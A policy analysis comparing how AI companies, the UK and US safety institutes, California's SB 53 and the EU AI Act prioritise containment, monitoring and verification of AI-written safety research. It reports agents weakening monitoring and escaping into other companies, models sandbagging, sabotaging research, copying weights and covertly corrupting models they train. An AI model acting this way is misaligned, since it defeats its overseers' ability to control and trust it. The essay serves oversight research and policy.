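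OpenAI's most useful measure against spoiled research is a way to repair the damage afterwards. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports that a developer should be able to trace every later use of a misaligned model's output, for example as training data or as grades for another model, and remove its effects. If a model turned out to have been misaligned for three months, records of those uses could let the company retrain only the affected models, when it might otherwise have to distrust everything it trained in that time.

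Tracing is harder when the output is an idea. If a misleading report led a researcher to abandon a good line of work, no record would connect the report to that choice. Developers could reduce the problem by noting which AI-written results influenced each major decision, which would take a few minutes each time.

OpenAI's priorities for internal use are more conventional. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports that the company concentrates on models that bypass security limits, leak data or send sensitive information to unauthorised places. But OpenAI's December post says it wants its tests to cover more realistic research work, which could eventually include sabotage. There may also be a more ordinary problem, as Mowshowitz mentions in *AI #194* a finding that GPT-6 Astra underperforms on safety research tasks.

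Anthropic lists two pathways for undermining safety research, one diffuse and one targeted. This is an advantage because the company must then make a separate argument about each. But the safeguards it describes check code more than experiments.

Anthropic's sabotage reports are also about harmful actions by the AI, and their diffuse pathway covers only deliberate underperformance. Slop therefore gets little attention in them, although it could lead to the same bad decision as deliberate underperformance. If Wentworth is right that slop is the greater danger, a company could rate the risk from every sabotage pathway as very low and still be badly wrong about whether its next model was safe. The same check can catch both slop and deliberate underperformance, so Anthropic could extend its reports to cover slop without much extra work.

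The table compares the three companies' published positions as of early December 2026.

| | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threats named | Getting round restrictions, misleading users, improper actions, unauthorised coordination | Loss of control, work sabotage, direct harm | Eight pathways in the August report |
| Order of threats | None | None | Earlier reports number them, with no stated ranking |
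| Safeguards it relies on most | Containment and monitoring in training, then alignment and system controls | Alignment, backed by monitoring and access control | Code review, monitoring and containment, in no stated order |
| What triggers more | Dangerous abilities, a new stage of use, or poor alignment results | Ability to speed up AI research, evade detection or carry out attacks | Approach to a capability threshold |
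| Spoiled research | Not among its listed tests, but guidelines call for tracing bad output | A threat group of its own | Two pathways of its own |
| In force | Offline training, monitoring of internal tool use, Control Room | Much of the access control and monitoring of written reasoning | Regular risk reports, code review, monitoring |
| Planned or unfinished | Formal framework for safety cases, wider tests of research work | Later detection levels, merger with the Frontier Safety Framework | Outside evaluators with the access of employees |

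## What do government institutes and laws put first?

Most government work on AI safety is about misuse by people, such as cyberattacks and weapons development. Government work on AIs that might act against their own developers pays more attention to concentrated threats than to diffuse ones. The main exception is the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which treats sabotage of safety research as a problem in its own right. California and the European Union both regulate advanced AI, but a developer could comply with either law while leaving most of its AI-written research unchecked.

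### The UK AI Security Institute

AISI's 2025 *Our Research Agenda* divides the Institute's work on specific risks into six areas: cyber misuse, dual-use science, criminal misuse, autonomous systems, societal resilience and human influence. Loss of control falls mainly under autonomous systems. The agenda doesn't rank the areas, but it gives three reasons for choosing a piece of work: the risk could cause severe and widespread harm or threaten national security, the most advanced models make it notably worse, or a government-backed body is best placed to reduce it.

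The last reason probably favours some safeguards over others. A government body can test models from rival companies and consult the security services, which helps it study theft and escape. It is less able to check a developer's everyday research, because the developer holds the data and employs the people who understand the experiments.

AISI's control team mostly studies AIs working inside frontier developers' systems, where they may have access to sensitive code and infrastructure. It has built ControlArena, a set of simulated workplaces in which an agent does a legitimate job while secretly attempting something harmful. The team planned to focus on four harmful tasks: stealing model weights, stealing secrets, starting a rogue internal deployment and sabotaging safety research. The first three are concentrated threats.

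The autonomous systems team has similar priorities. It has built 50 tests of the abilities an AI would need to copy itself across the internet. In one, the AI must secretly copy a model's weights while doing its assigned work, with another AI watching. The team also planned to test whether an AI could secretly add flaws to a developer's code that would make the weights easier to steal. Its plans cover research sabotage more briefly.

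The agenda comes closest to setting a priority when it calls sandbagging a particular concern, because a model that hid a dangerous ability could delay the safeguards against it. The team wanted to test for models that behave well until they see evidence that the date is after their pre-release tests. Sandbagging is hard to place on the spectrum from concentrated to diffuse threats, because a model might need to underperform on only one test to win its release, or on thousands of tasks to hold back safety research.

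AISI's alignment team starts with honesty, partly because an honest AI could help with the rest of alignment research without sabotaging it. AISI recognises slop as a separate problem, because an honest AI could still be wrong. It also notes that continued training might keep a model honest on average without making every answer honest, and that a single dishonest answer could be dangerous when the stakes are high. This resembles Christiano's distinction between low-stakes and high-stakes decisions. Honesty on average would help a lot against diffuse sabotage but much less against an AI that needs to lie only once.

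The Institute expects to depend more on alignment in the longer term. AISI's *How we’re addressing the gap between AI capabilities and mitigations* warns that control methods are unreliable beyond a certain level of AI ability, because auditing becomes too hard for humans without further scientific progress.

### What the Institute invites others to study

The Alignment Project, through which UK AISI supports outside research, separates the threats more clearly. UK AISI lists three targets for work on monitoring and control, without ranking them. The table shows the work it invites, not the grants it has awarded.

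| Target | Work invited |
|---|---|
| Concentrated failures | Realistic test settings, simulated attacks on safeguards, trials of human auditors, and ways to limit what agents can do |
| Research sabotage | Oversight that an AI cannot easily subvert, ways to train out bad behaviour, and ways to counter sandbagging |
| Covert corruption of other models | Studies of how an AI could secretly corrupt a model it helps train, and of how to prevent this |

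UK AISI's work on training out bad behaviour addresses a gap in Christiano's case for delayed review, which depends on how much damage an AI can do before its developer corrects it. The institute wants researchers to measure how many examples of misbehaviour a developer needs before training removes it, using models deliberately built to resist correction. If a hundred examples are enough, a developer can let small acts of sabotage happen and then fix them, but if it takes a million, the AI may do the damage before training corrects it.

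An AI that has permission to train other models for its experiments could covertly corrupt one of them. It might give the model a hidden loyalty, or get it to do secret research and pass back the results. This would look like research, and the training data, the logs and the new model's ordinary behaviour could all look normal, so UK AISI treats it as a possible route to a rogue internal deployment.

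The proposed defences combine research verification with containment. Before approving an experiment, a developer could make the AI justify its main design choices or even individual pieces of training data. Auditors could also examine early versions of the new model, which may misbehave openly before they learn to do so only in response to a secret signal. The developer could also give the first AI a summary of the results instead of the raw data, though the summary might be less useful for research.

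None of the three topics under research sabotage covers checking a finished experiment. The trials of human auditors come under concentrated failures, and the auditors in them look for security flaws and suspicious actions. The Institute works on research verification elsewhere, including in its two studies of whether models sabotage safety research and the paper by Bowkis and colleagues. But an outside researcher would find less guidance here on studying how to check AI-written papers than on studying weight theft.

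UK AISI says many of these topics need teams of three to ten people. The Challenge Fund, a separate AISI programme, offered academics and nonprofits up to £200,000. At £80,000 per person per year, that would pay a team of five for six months. Grants of this size suit a single experiment better than a lasting research group. This limitation may matter more for diffuse threats because the methods for studying them are less developed.

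AISI also depends on developers' cooperation. A company can withhold even a leading model, as Anthropic did when it chose not to give AISI Mythos 5.1 before release.

### The United States

The American counterpart is a small centre within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. It was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation until the government renamed it in 2026. The Trump administration calls AI "super intelligence", according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the centre as the industry's main contact in government for testing and joint research.

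In March, NIST (2026) listed five areas of focus for the centre: AI adoption at home, adoption of American AI abroad, competition with China, secure deployment, and protection of American AI from adversaries. It tested models for general ability, for dangerous skills in hacking, chemistry and biology, and for resistance to hijacking, in which an outsider tricks an agent into doing harm. It also compared Chinese models with American ones. The list did not include escape or research sabotage.

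In January, CAISI (2026) asked the public for advice on making AI agents more secure and gave hijacking and backdoor attacks as examples of the danger. This request and the previous document both focus mainly on outsiders who turn an agent against its owner. The centre had also published research on agents that cheat in tests, which is more relevant to research verification, though NIST presented it as part of securing agents.

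In summer 2026, rogue AI agents breached several companies, which brought concentrated threats onto the US government's agenda. Weeks later, in early August, the White House completed a voluntary framework for testing advanced models' hacking abilities (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). On 16 October, NIST and two national security agencies published ten voluntary practices to help companies prevent and handle incidents when training and testing AI agents.

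National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains the main new term in these practices, the "SI control incident", in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that compromise the operator's rules, controls or security. Unlike an ordinary cybersecurity incident, which targets a computer system, an SI control incident originates with the AI. The term excludes harm done by an agent that an outsider has hijacked, so it covers almost exactly what the centre's earlier work had left out.

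Under the practices, companies should pay particular attention to the risk that an agent might copy model weights or run a model without monitoring. The first could lead to self-exfiltration and the second to a rogue internal deployment. Greenblatt ranked both threats near the top in 2025, but the centre did not include them in its own list in March.

Many of the other practices also concern containment and monitoring. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, companies should limit agents' network access to an approved list, have shutdown policies for when monitors fail or someone tampers with them, and start a training run only if senior leaders accept the risk. The shutdown practice would have applied when the two OpenAI agents weakened the company's monitoring that same month.

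Research sabotage fits the new definition poorly. If an agent left unfavourable results out of a safety report, a company could argue that the agent had broken an implicit rule meant to keep people informed. But the definition requires significant actions, and a saboteur could spread the harm over hundreds of omissions that each seemed minor. Slop would almost never qualify, because a badly designed experiment breaks no rule. A company could therefore report every control incident it found, and the government would still not know whether the company's safety research was sound.

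Some of the practices would help with research anyway. Companies should keep logs that agents cannot alter, and investigators should have people verify the key facts and cross-check them with models from a different family. Developers could do the same for important experiments with little extra preparation. The advice on recovery is also relevant, since it includes not retraining a model in ways that make later misbehaviour harder to detect.

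It's uncertain how much the centre can do to promote the practices. An Associated Press report, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), puts its funding at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. In November the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing reports on how safely particular AI systems performed. Staff had also recently begun reporting informally to the White House. Critics fear this could lead officials to alter or suppress findings.

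The centre still publishes guidance, and NIST is taking comments until February 2027 on a draft about how to measure "uplift", the extra help an AI gives its user. In October, FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reported on a test, made with the centre, of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could serve good or bad purposes. Misuse therefore remains a large part of the centre's work. MeriTalk reports that NIST also plans a group on agents' abilities, monitoring and containment, and may write separate guidance on AI systems that cause harm without a cyberattack. That guidance could eventually cover faulty research, but NIST has not promised this.

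The centre also has agreements to test companies' models before release. CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, which build on renegotiated versions of earlier partnerships. A test just before release may come after research sabotage has already happened, because by then the model could have spent months helping its developer with safety research.

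### What experts from 13 countries agree on

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest international list of priorities. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed, including staff of AI companies in the United States and China, government institutes, universities and charities. Some came from the British, Japanese and South Korean safety institutes and the EU's AI Office, but nobody came from the American centre. They contributed as individuals, so the document does not bind their employers or governments.

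The document, published in July, calls three groups of research priorities critical in light of the past year. One is to prevent misuse and make society more resilient to it. Another is to make open-weight models safer, since anyone can download and alter them. The third is to find ways to test and control AIs that resist oversight. A longer list for policymakers covers seven areas, including cyberattacks, child safety and mental health, and puts loss of control last. The order may not reflect priority, but most of the areas concern harm from people who misuse AI or from products that fail their users.

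The section on loss of control covers diffuse threats more fully than the American practices do. It points out that developers increasingly use AIs to oversee other AIs, including in safety tests, and that nobody has verified that the overseers are aligned. Bengio and colleagues therefore want research on how to verify this. Such research would help against research sabotage, because a dishonest or careless overseer could approve flawed experiments for months. However, the list for policymakers does not name sabotage of safety research, and it focuses more on whether people can trust the AI that checks the work than on whether the work is right.

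The document also proposes that developers measure how far AI has automated their research. Possible measures include how research effort divides between people and AIs, how often AIs try to subvert their developers, and whether automated safety research keeps pace with automated work on new abilities. For diffuse threats, the division of effort would probably be a more useful measure than the number of subversion attempts, because a count would mostly pick up obvious attempts. If a government knew that AIs wrote 80% of a company's safety experiments, it could ask what share of those experiments anyone had repeated.

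Checking AI research may also carry a risk that governments should consider. Bengio and colleagues warn that methods for overseeing very capable AIs could help companies build models that people cannot reliably monitor. For example, a better way to grade AI-written research could also help train an AI to do more research. This risk is a reason to fund checks that expose errors without providing a training signal, such as independent replication, rather than to leave the research unchecked.

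The contributors also observe that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and that companies need stronger incentives to use them. Voluntary practices create only weak incentives. Laws can create stronger ones, so it matters which safeguards they require.

### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws, but only Congress or the courts can override the act.

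SB 53 requires such a company to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain how the company protects unreleased model weights from theft by insiders or outsiders, and how it manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The company must also send the state's emergency services office a summary of any assessment of that internal risk, normally every three months. These requirements make the law unusually relevant to rogue internal deployments and research sabotage.

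The act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model that gives expert help with certain weapons, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user. A concentrated threat fits this definition easily, but research sabotage fits only indirectly, if it leads the developer to trust a model that later causes such an incident.

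A developer could probably comply with SB 53 without checking its AI-written research. The act requires a company to describe its approach to internal risk but does not prescribe the approach. If a company's framework promised that people would repeat every experiment behind a release decision, the company would have to do it. If the framework relied on monitoring and access controls, the act would not clearly require more. Holding companies to their own frameworks lets careful ones bind themselves to stricter checks, but it also gives less careful ones a reason to promise little.

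The act bans materially false or misleading claims about catastrophic risk, which might put some pressure on companies to check safety results produced by AI. But it excuses statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances, and a company that honestly repeated a false result from a safety experiment run by an AI could try to use this defence. The defence would be less convincing if the company had checked nothing and already knew that the model often stated guesses as facts, as Anthropic reported of Mythos 5.

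Companies must also report critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days. Theft of model weights counts only if it leads to death or injury, so a model that copied its own weights out of the company might not qualify until someone was hurt or killed. A model deceiving its developer to subvert controls or monitoring can count even if nobody is hurt, provided this happens outside a test designed to bring out such behaviour and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. A model's deliberate sabotage of safety research might meet that description. However, the reporting duty covers only incidents a company discovers and does not require it to look for sabotaged experiments.

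### The EU's AI Act and Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act has applied to providers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to fine them in August 2026. The strictest duties cover models with "systemic risk", a category that normally includes any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. Providers must test these models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity.

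The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives companies a voluntary way to show that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it that year. Its safety chapter requires signatories to assess four risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers much the same areas, which suggests that a regulator's list can shape a company's own. Neither document lists research sabotage as a separate risk.

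The Code is more specific about concentrated threats. Signatories must protect model weights from insiders as well as outsiders, including by using sealed environments to reduce the risk of self-exfiltration. They must normally report a serious cybersecurity breach, including self-exfiltration, within five days. The Code also asks them to check training data for signs of tampering.

Unlike SB 53, the Code contains a standard that bears directly on some AI-written research. Tests used to assess systemic risk must be scientifically rigorous, meaning that they measure what they claim to, apply to real conditions and can be reproduced. Signatories must also try to prevent models from sandbagging. If an AI designed and ran one of these tests, the company would need good reason to believe the test was sound, and checking it would be the simplest way to establish that.

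That standard covers only a small part of safety research. Suppose an AI runs 500 experiments to develop a new alignment method, then 20 tests of the finished model for the company's report to regulators. The Code would require rigour in the tests but would not clearly require anyone to check the experiments. A mistake in those experiments could lead the company to rely on a method that doesn't work.

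The AI Act also has a gap for internal use. It mainly regulates models on the European market, and its introductory text excludes models used purely for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service and do not affect people's rights. It is unclear whether safety research would fall within that exclusion. A company might argue that an internal research model it never meant to release, like the one that did most of the damage at Hugging Face, was outside the Act.

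The table compares the two laws with the voluntary rules.

| Rule | Status | Most relevant duty on concentrated threats | Could a developer comply without checking its AI-written research? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US incident practices | Voluntary, published October 2026 | Restrict copying of weights and unmonitored use of models | Yes |
| California's SB 53 | In effect since January 2026 | Publish and follow a plan for securing weights and managing internal risk | Probably, unless its own plan promises checks |
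| EU AI Act | Duties since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 | Reduce systemic risks and keep the model secure | Probably, apart from the required model tests |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary, published July 2025 | Assess loss of control and guard against self-exfiltration | Mostly, but tests of systemic risk must be rigorous |

The European standard is narrow in scope, but the size of the EU's fines makes it important. California can fine a company up to $1 million per violation. The EU can fine a provider of general-purpose models up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $50 billion, the EU maximum is $1.5 billion. A company deciding which AI-written work to check first therefore has a strong legal reason to start with the tests it reports to the EU, even if a hidden mistake in its earlier alignment research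 would be more dangerous.

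## Why do the three groups set different priorities?

Control researchers, developers and governments probably disagree less than their priorities suggest about which threat is more likely. Much of the difference in priorities seems to come from how much of a burden each safeguard places on the group that has to install it, and from which failures the public hears about. This explanation is hard to test because none of the groups publishes how it divides its effort among containment, monitoring and research verification. The available figures suggest that monitoring gets far more effort than research verification, even from groups that take research sabotage seriously.

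### Published figures on effort

The usual starting point for staff numbers is Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), which estimated that 5 to 50 people worked full-time on AI control and listed 22 of their papers and posts. The range is wide because the review was based on public information and about two hours of work per topic, and the estimate is now out of date. The review also left out secure data centres, which are a large part of containment. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) put the whole technical field at about 600 full-time staff, which would make control between 1% and 8% of the field, though the two surveys may define the field differently.

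The table combines staff and paper counts from the review's website, Shallow Review, with what companies disclosed in 2026.

| Kind of work | Full-time staff, 2025 | Papers and posts, 2025 | Disclosed effort, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Containment | No estimate | No count | About 150 Anthropic engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy |
| Monitoring of models' written reasoning | 10–100 | 17 | At OpenAI, roughly 20% of the computing power it monitors |
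| Safeguards on models in use, including those against misuse | Over 100 | 6 | No total |
| AIs supervising the improvement of other AIs, a neighbour of research verification | 1–10 | 8 | No figure |

OpenAI's 20% figure does not show what share of its budget goes to monitoring. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* points out that the company has not said how much of its computing power it monitors. Monitoring would use 2% of the total if it covered a tenth of that computing power, and 18% if it covered nine tenths.

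Anthropic has come closest to publishing a safety budget. Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research in a sample week in July 2026 went to safety work. For research carried out by AI itself, the share was 12%. Anthropic calls these figures conservative because it counted work as capability work when it helped safety and capability equally. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* (2026) notes that some safety research also depends more on people than on computing power. Anthropic's draft prospectus for its stock market listing gave no figure for spending on safety research.

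Even a small share of a frontier developer's computing budget is large by the standards of government institutes. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). If only a quarter of that went to research, 6% of the six-month research spending would be about $134 million. That is more than AISI's annual budget, which Mint's *AI oversight* puts at about £66 million.

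Anthropic has also published figures on its monitoring. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that about 30,000 agents were working on the company's main internal platform at any one time in August. A monitor screened every action before it ran and blocked about one decision in 47,000, or roughly 700 a day. A second system reviewed finished work and flagged about 100,000 records a week for more automated checks, and about 50 of those reached a person. If each took an hour to read, reading them all would take little more than one full-time job.

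The AI Security Institute (AISI) does only a small amount of control work itself. In a recruitment notice from September, its Control Red Team describes itself as part of a group of about a dozen people who attack developers' safeguards. On the advertised pay, a dozen staff would cost about £1 million to £2 million a year including pensions, or 1% to 3% of AISI's budget, excluding computing power. AISI's fund for outside research, the Alignment Project, is larger. AISI reports that the first round awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects, an average of about £450,000 each. That total does not separate work on escape from work on sabotage.

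None of the three companies has published comparable figures for research verification, such as how many AI-written experiments its staff repeat or how many people do the checking. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much research AI does, how well the company oversees its agents' actions, and where its computing power goes, but not whether the research is right. A company that can count a billion agent decisions in a month could presumably also count repeated experiments.

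### Whose losses count

Control researchers mostly worry about humanity losing control to AI. In a conversation on the Redwood Research blog, Greenblatt put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI at about 35% and the chance of any catastrophic outcome, including a takeover, at about 50%. A company also has to think about customers, lawsuits and investors. Anthropic's public prospectus lists 88 risk factors, and Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026) reports that the first is about models acting in unintended or misaligned ways. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, complains that the filing mentions existential risk only briefly and mostly treats alignment as a routine problem.

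A company probably bears a larger share of the loss from an escape than from sabotaged safety research. Even a minor escape brings investigations and repairs that the company has to pay for, whereas most of the harm from sabotaged research would come later and fall on everyone. How the company should divide a given budget depends on the ratio between the two risks, so bearing only part of the loss changes the division only if the shares differ. By the earlier formula, a company that counted escape twice as heavily because of this difference would move about 1.7 of its ten units of effort towards containment.

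The explanation fits governments best. The British budget of October 2026 included £165 million for biosecurity, £154 million for cyber defence and an extra £120 million for AISI, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026). These are mostly familiar national security concerns. AISI's interest in sabotaged safety research is harder to explain this way, because the threat to the country is indirect.

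The idea that the groups fear different losses fits Anthropic worst, because it can't explain a mismatch in the company's sabotage reports. The reports are about catastrophe for the world and list diffuse sabotage of safety research first, yet most of the safeguards they describe are suited to stopping theft, escape or bad code.

### Future schemers or today's overeager agents

Redwood's researchers plan for an AI that is trying to defeat its developer's safeguards. Companies have to deal with agents that break rules to finish a job. When Anthropic raised its misalignment rating in August, it said it had seen models take misaligned actions while trying to complete difficult tasks, according to a news report carried by Webull. OpenAI's list of failures to test for likewise consists largely of behaviour the company has already seen.

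But this difference in outlook separates OpenAI from Google DeepMind at least as clearly as it separates companies from outsiders. Google DeepMind and the AI Security Institute are both planning for later systems. Google DeepMind's roadmap has separate stages for models that get better at hiding. The AI Security Institute wants its control team to work out how an AI attacker would operate inside a developer, and how to estimate a monitor's recall for dangerous behaviour that nobody has yet seen.

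A focus on present agents also doesn't justify neglecting research verification, because slop is already a problem. A company that expected no scheming would still need to know whether its agents' experiments were sound, particularly when Claude already leads about a quarter of Anthropic's research and development. Planning for today's agents explains OpenAI's attention to unauthorised actions, but it doesn't adequately explain the lack of published effort on checking results.

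### What outsiders can see

Outsiders usually learn late, and only in part, how AI companies use AI internally. METR recently investigated how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic and found that progress was roughly twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of about 1.3 to 3 times. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR as saying that the published version leaves out some of the findings that most influenced its view of the risk. Readers who disagree with METR therefore lack some of the best evidence.

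Poor access seems to have affected forecasts too. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected a substantial speed-up, and Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up research this year by only 1.15 to 1.3 times. If research is more automated than outsiders thought, agents have had more chances to spoil it, and the stage at which Greenblatt thinks a large rogue internal deployment becomes plausible is closer. This is a reason for more safety effort overall, but it doesn't clearly favour work on either threat.

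People who have read the same document can also disagree. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* concluded that part of Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other problems, METR thought a staff survey's sample was too small and its questions were not detailed enough. More access would not have settled that dispute, because it was about how much the evidence could prove.

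This explanation also fits poorly with developers' published safeguards. Transformer reports that people inside the industry tend to worry most about quiet sabotage, so if access to internal evidence determined priorities, developers should put the most into research verification. Their safeguards instead tend to emphasize other threats. Insiders may well be more worried than their companies' plans suggest, but in that case something other than access to evidence determines where the effort goes.

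### Who pays for the delay

A developer that pauses for six months loses customers and possibly its lead, while Redwood and AISI lose nothing. In its draft prospectus, Anthropic acknowledged that safety research competes with model development for computing power, money and skilled researchers, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*. Anthropic also told investors in the draft that it needs a continuous series of releases to stay competitive. Mowshowitz interprets the later public filing to mean that Anthropic will let evaluators work inside the company but will not slow down unless the rest of the industry does.

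The effort a measure requires also affects choices within security. In May, Anthropic postponed the first phase of its most ambitious security research from mid-May to the end of September so that people could work on general improvements. It expected those improvements to do more for safety, which is a good reason. After early discussions, it also doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years. OpenAI has since taken its most advanced training offline. That is a much smaller step than isolating a whole company, but it suggests that a developer's view of what is feasible can change quickly after a bad enough incident.

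Still, developers have shown that they will accept disruption for the sake of containment. Besides OpenAI's two stops, Anthropic disclosed in its October filing that it had delayed training a powerful model because of security concerns. So how demanding a safeguard is overall does not fully explain the pattern, but the kind of resource it uses may. Monitoring mainly uses computing power and runs alongside the work. Containment is disruptive to install, but afterwards most of it needs only maintenance. Careful checking of research needs experts every week, and they are often the people a company most wants to put on new research. A developer that is short of such experts will find monitoring the easiest of the three to expand, whatever it believes about the threats.

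This is probably the best explanation for the gap between developers and control researchers. Greenblatt did account for cost by offering a different order of priorities for companies that won't pause. But that order puts getting useful, unsabotaged work first, so a company following it would need to spend more of its experts' time on checking. Developers have instead mostly expanded the safeguards their experts can leave running.

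### Which failures become public

A company has to explain an escape to the people harmed, and often to politicians. In August, Senator Bernie Sanders warned AI companies to slow down or face action in the Senate, and less than two weeks later OpenAI announced that it had slowed its development, as TechSpot notes. The same day, OpenAI said it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, most of which dated from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In September it began publishing regular reports on unexpected or unauthorised behaviour by its models.

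The British government's spending followed a similar pattern. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reported the extra £120 million for AISI in the context of the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents. The budget also provided £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit, which will investigate and respond to incidents involving rogue agents. That is about one and a half times the total awarded in the first round of the Alignment Project. The budget announced no equivalent unit to address misleading safety research, and probably no one had asked for one.

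Quiet failures sometimes become public, but often only because the company reports them. In August, Anthropic disclosed that it had run 133 million exchanges with contractors over eleven months with its bioweapon filters off, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. There was no outside victim to raise the alarm, as Hugging Face had in its own case. When research is flawed, the company may not notice any problem to report.

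The timing does not prove that publicity caused these decisions. OpenAI also pointed to new evidence that its Astra model might be dangerously good at hacking, which would have justified tighter security even without a break-in. Anthropic's large security drive began in April, before either company had disclosed a break-in. Control researchers had focused on escape and similar threats years earlier because those were simpler to study. Publicity explains where the new money went in 2026 much better than it explains the order in which anyone had listed the threats before then.

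### The case for a division of labour

On a more charitable reading, the groups largely agree but do different jobs. Researchers can think about systems that don't exist yet and invent ways to control them. Developers can install safeguards because they own the computers and employ the staff. A government institute can test the safeguards of rival companies and tell ministers what it finds. If each group does the job it is best at, their priorities should differ without any of them being wrong.

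The AI Security Institute's choices support this reading fairly well. It calls its focus on monitoring a "current bet" and gives two reasons for it: companies rely on monitoring most, and nobody has settled how to evaluate it. Neither reason depends on concentrated threats being more likely. The team tests monitors from Google DeepMind and Anthropic, among others, which no company could easily do with its rivals' monitors. Another of the institute's recruitment notices, *Sub Team Lead*, lists Redwood, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI as collaborators. Money also moves between the groups. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million to the Alignment Project, about a fifth of the fund, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

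Division of labour explains AISI's place in the field well, but it only partly explains why developers' priorities differ from Redwood's. Greenblatt's ranking is advice about what developers should do, not a list of jobs for Redwood, so a developer that puts its effort elsewhere is either rejecting the advice or finding it too expensive. Wentworth and Shlegeris also disagree because they hold different beliefs, even though both are researchers.

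The three groups divide the work sensibly, but none of them routinely checks AI-written safety research, and each could reasonably assume that the job belongs to another. Developers have the data and the experts, but checking is expensive for them and nobody outside demands it. Control researchers rarely see the experiments. AISI has tested whether models sabotage safety research in simulated settings, but those tests don't show whether the results a company has actually relied on were correct.

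Specialisation can also reinforce an imbalance. Researchers began with threats that monitors could catch, companies installed monitors partly because the methods were ready, and AISI now studies monitors because companies rely on them. Each step makes sense, but as a result all three groups are improving the same safeguard and share many of the same ideas about how it might fail. If those ideas are wrong, having three groups will help less than it seems.

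The arrangement also depends on companies choosing to take part. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes AISI's position as delicate while calls for regulation grow. AISI needs developers' goodwill to see their safeguards, and might see less if it demanded more. Some developers are already largely outside the arrangement. Arb Research estimated that safety teams made up less than 5% of staff at each of five large Western developers, and less than 1% at one, and wrote that Chinese companies often did not attempt to be safe. Even a good division of labour among Redwood, AISI and three companies would do little about a catastrophe that began elsewhere.

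Finally, none of the groups is responsible for comparing its work with the others'. Each can judge whether it is doing its own job well, but only somebody who sees a company's containment, monitoring and research together can tell whether an expert should move from one to another. Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators about the same access as its own risk assessment teams, which would let them make this comparison. Their planned tasks are to verify safety practices, report incidents and follow measurements like the ones Anthropic has published. The evaluators could do all of that and still overlook a gap in the checking of AI-written research, unless somebody adds a measure of how much of it people have checked.
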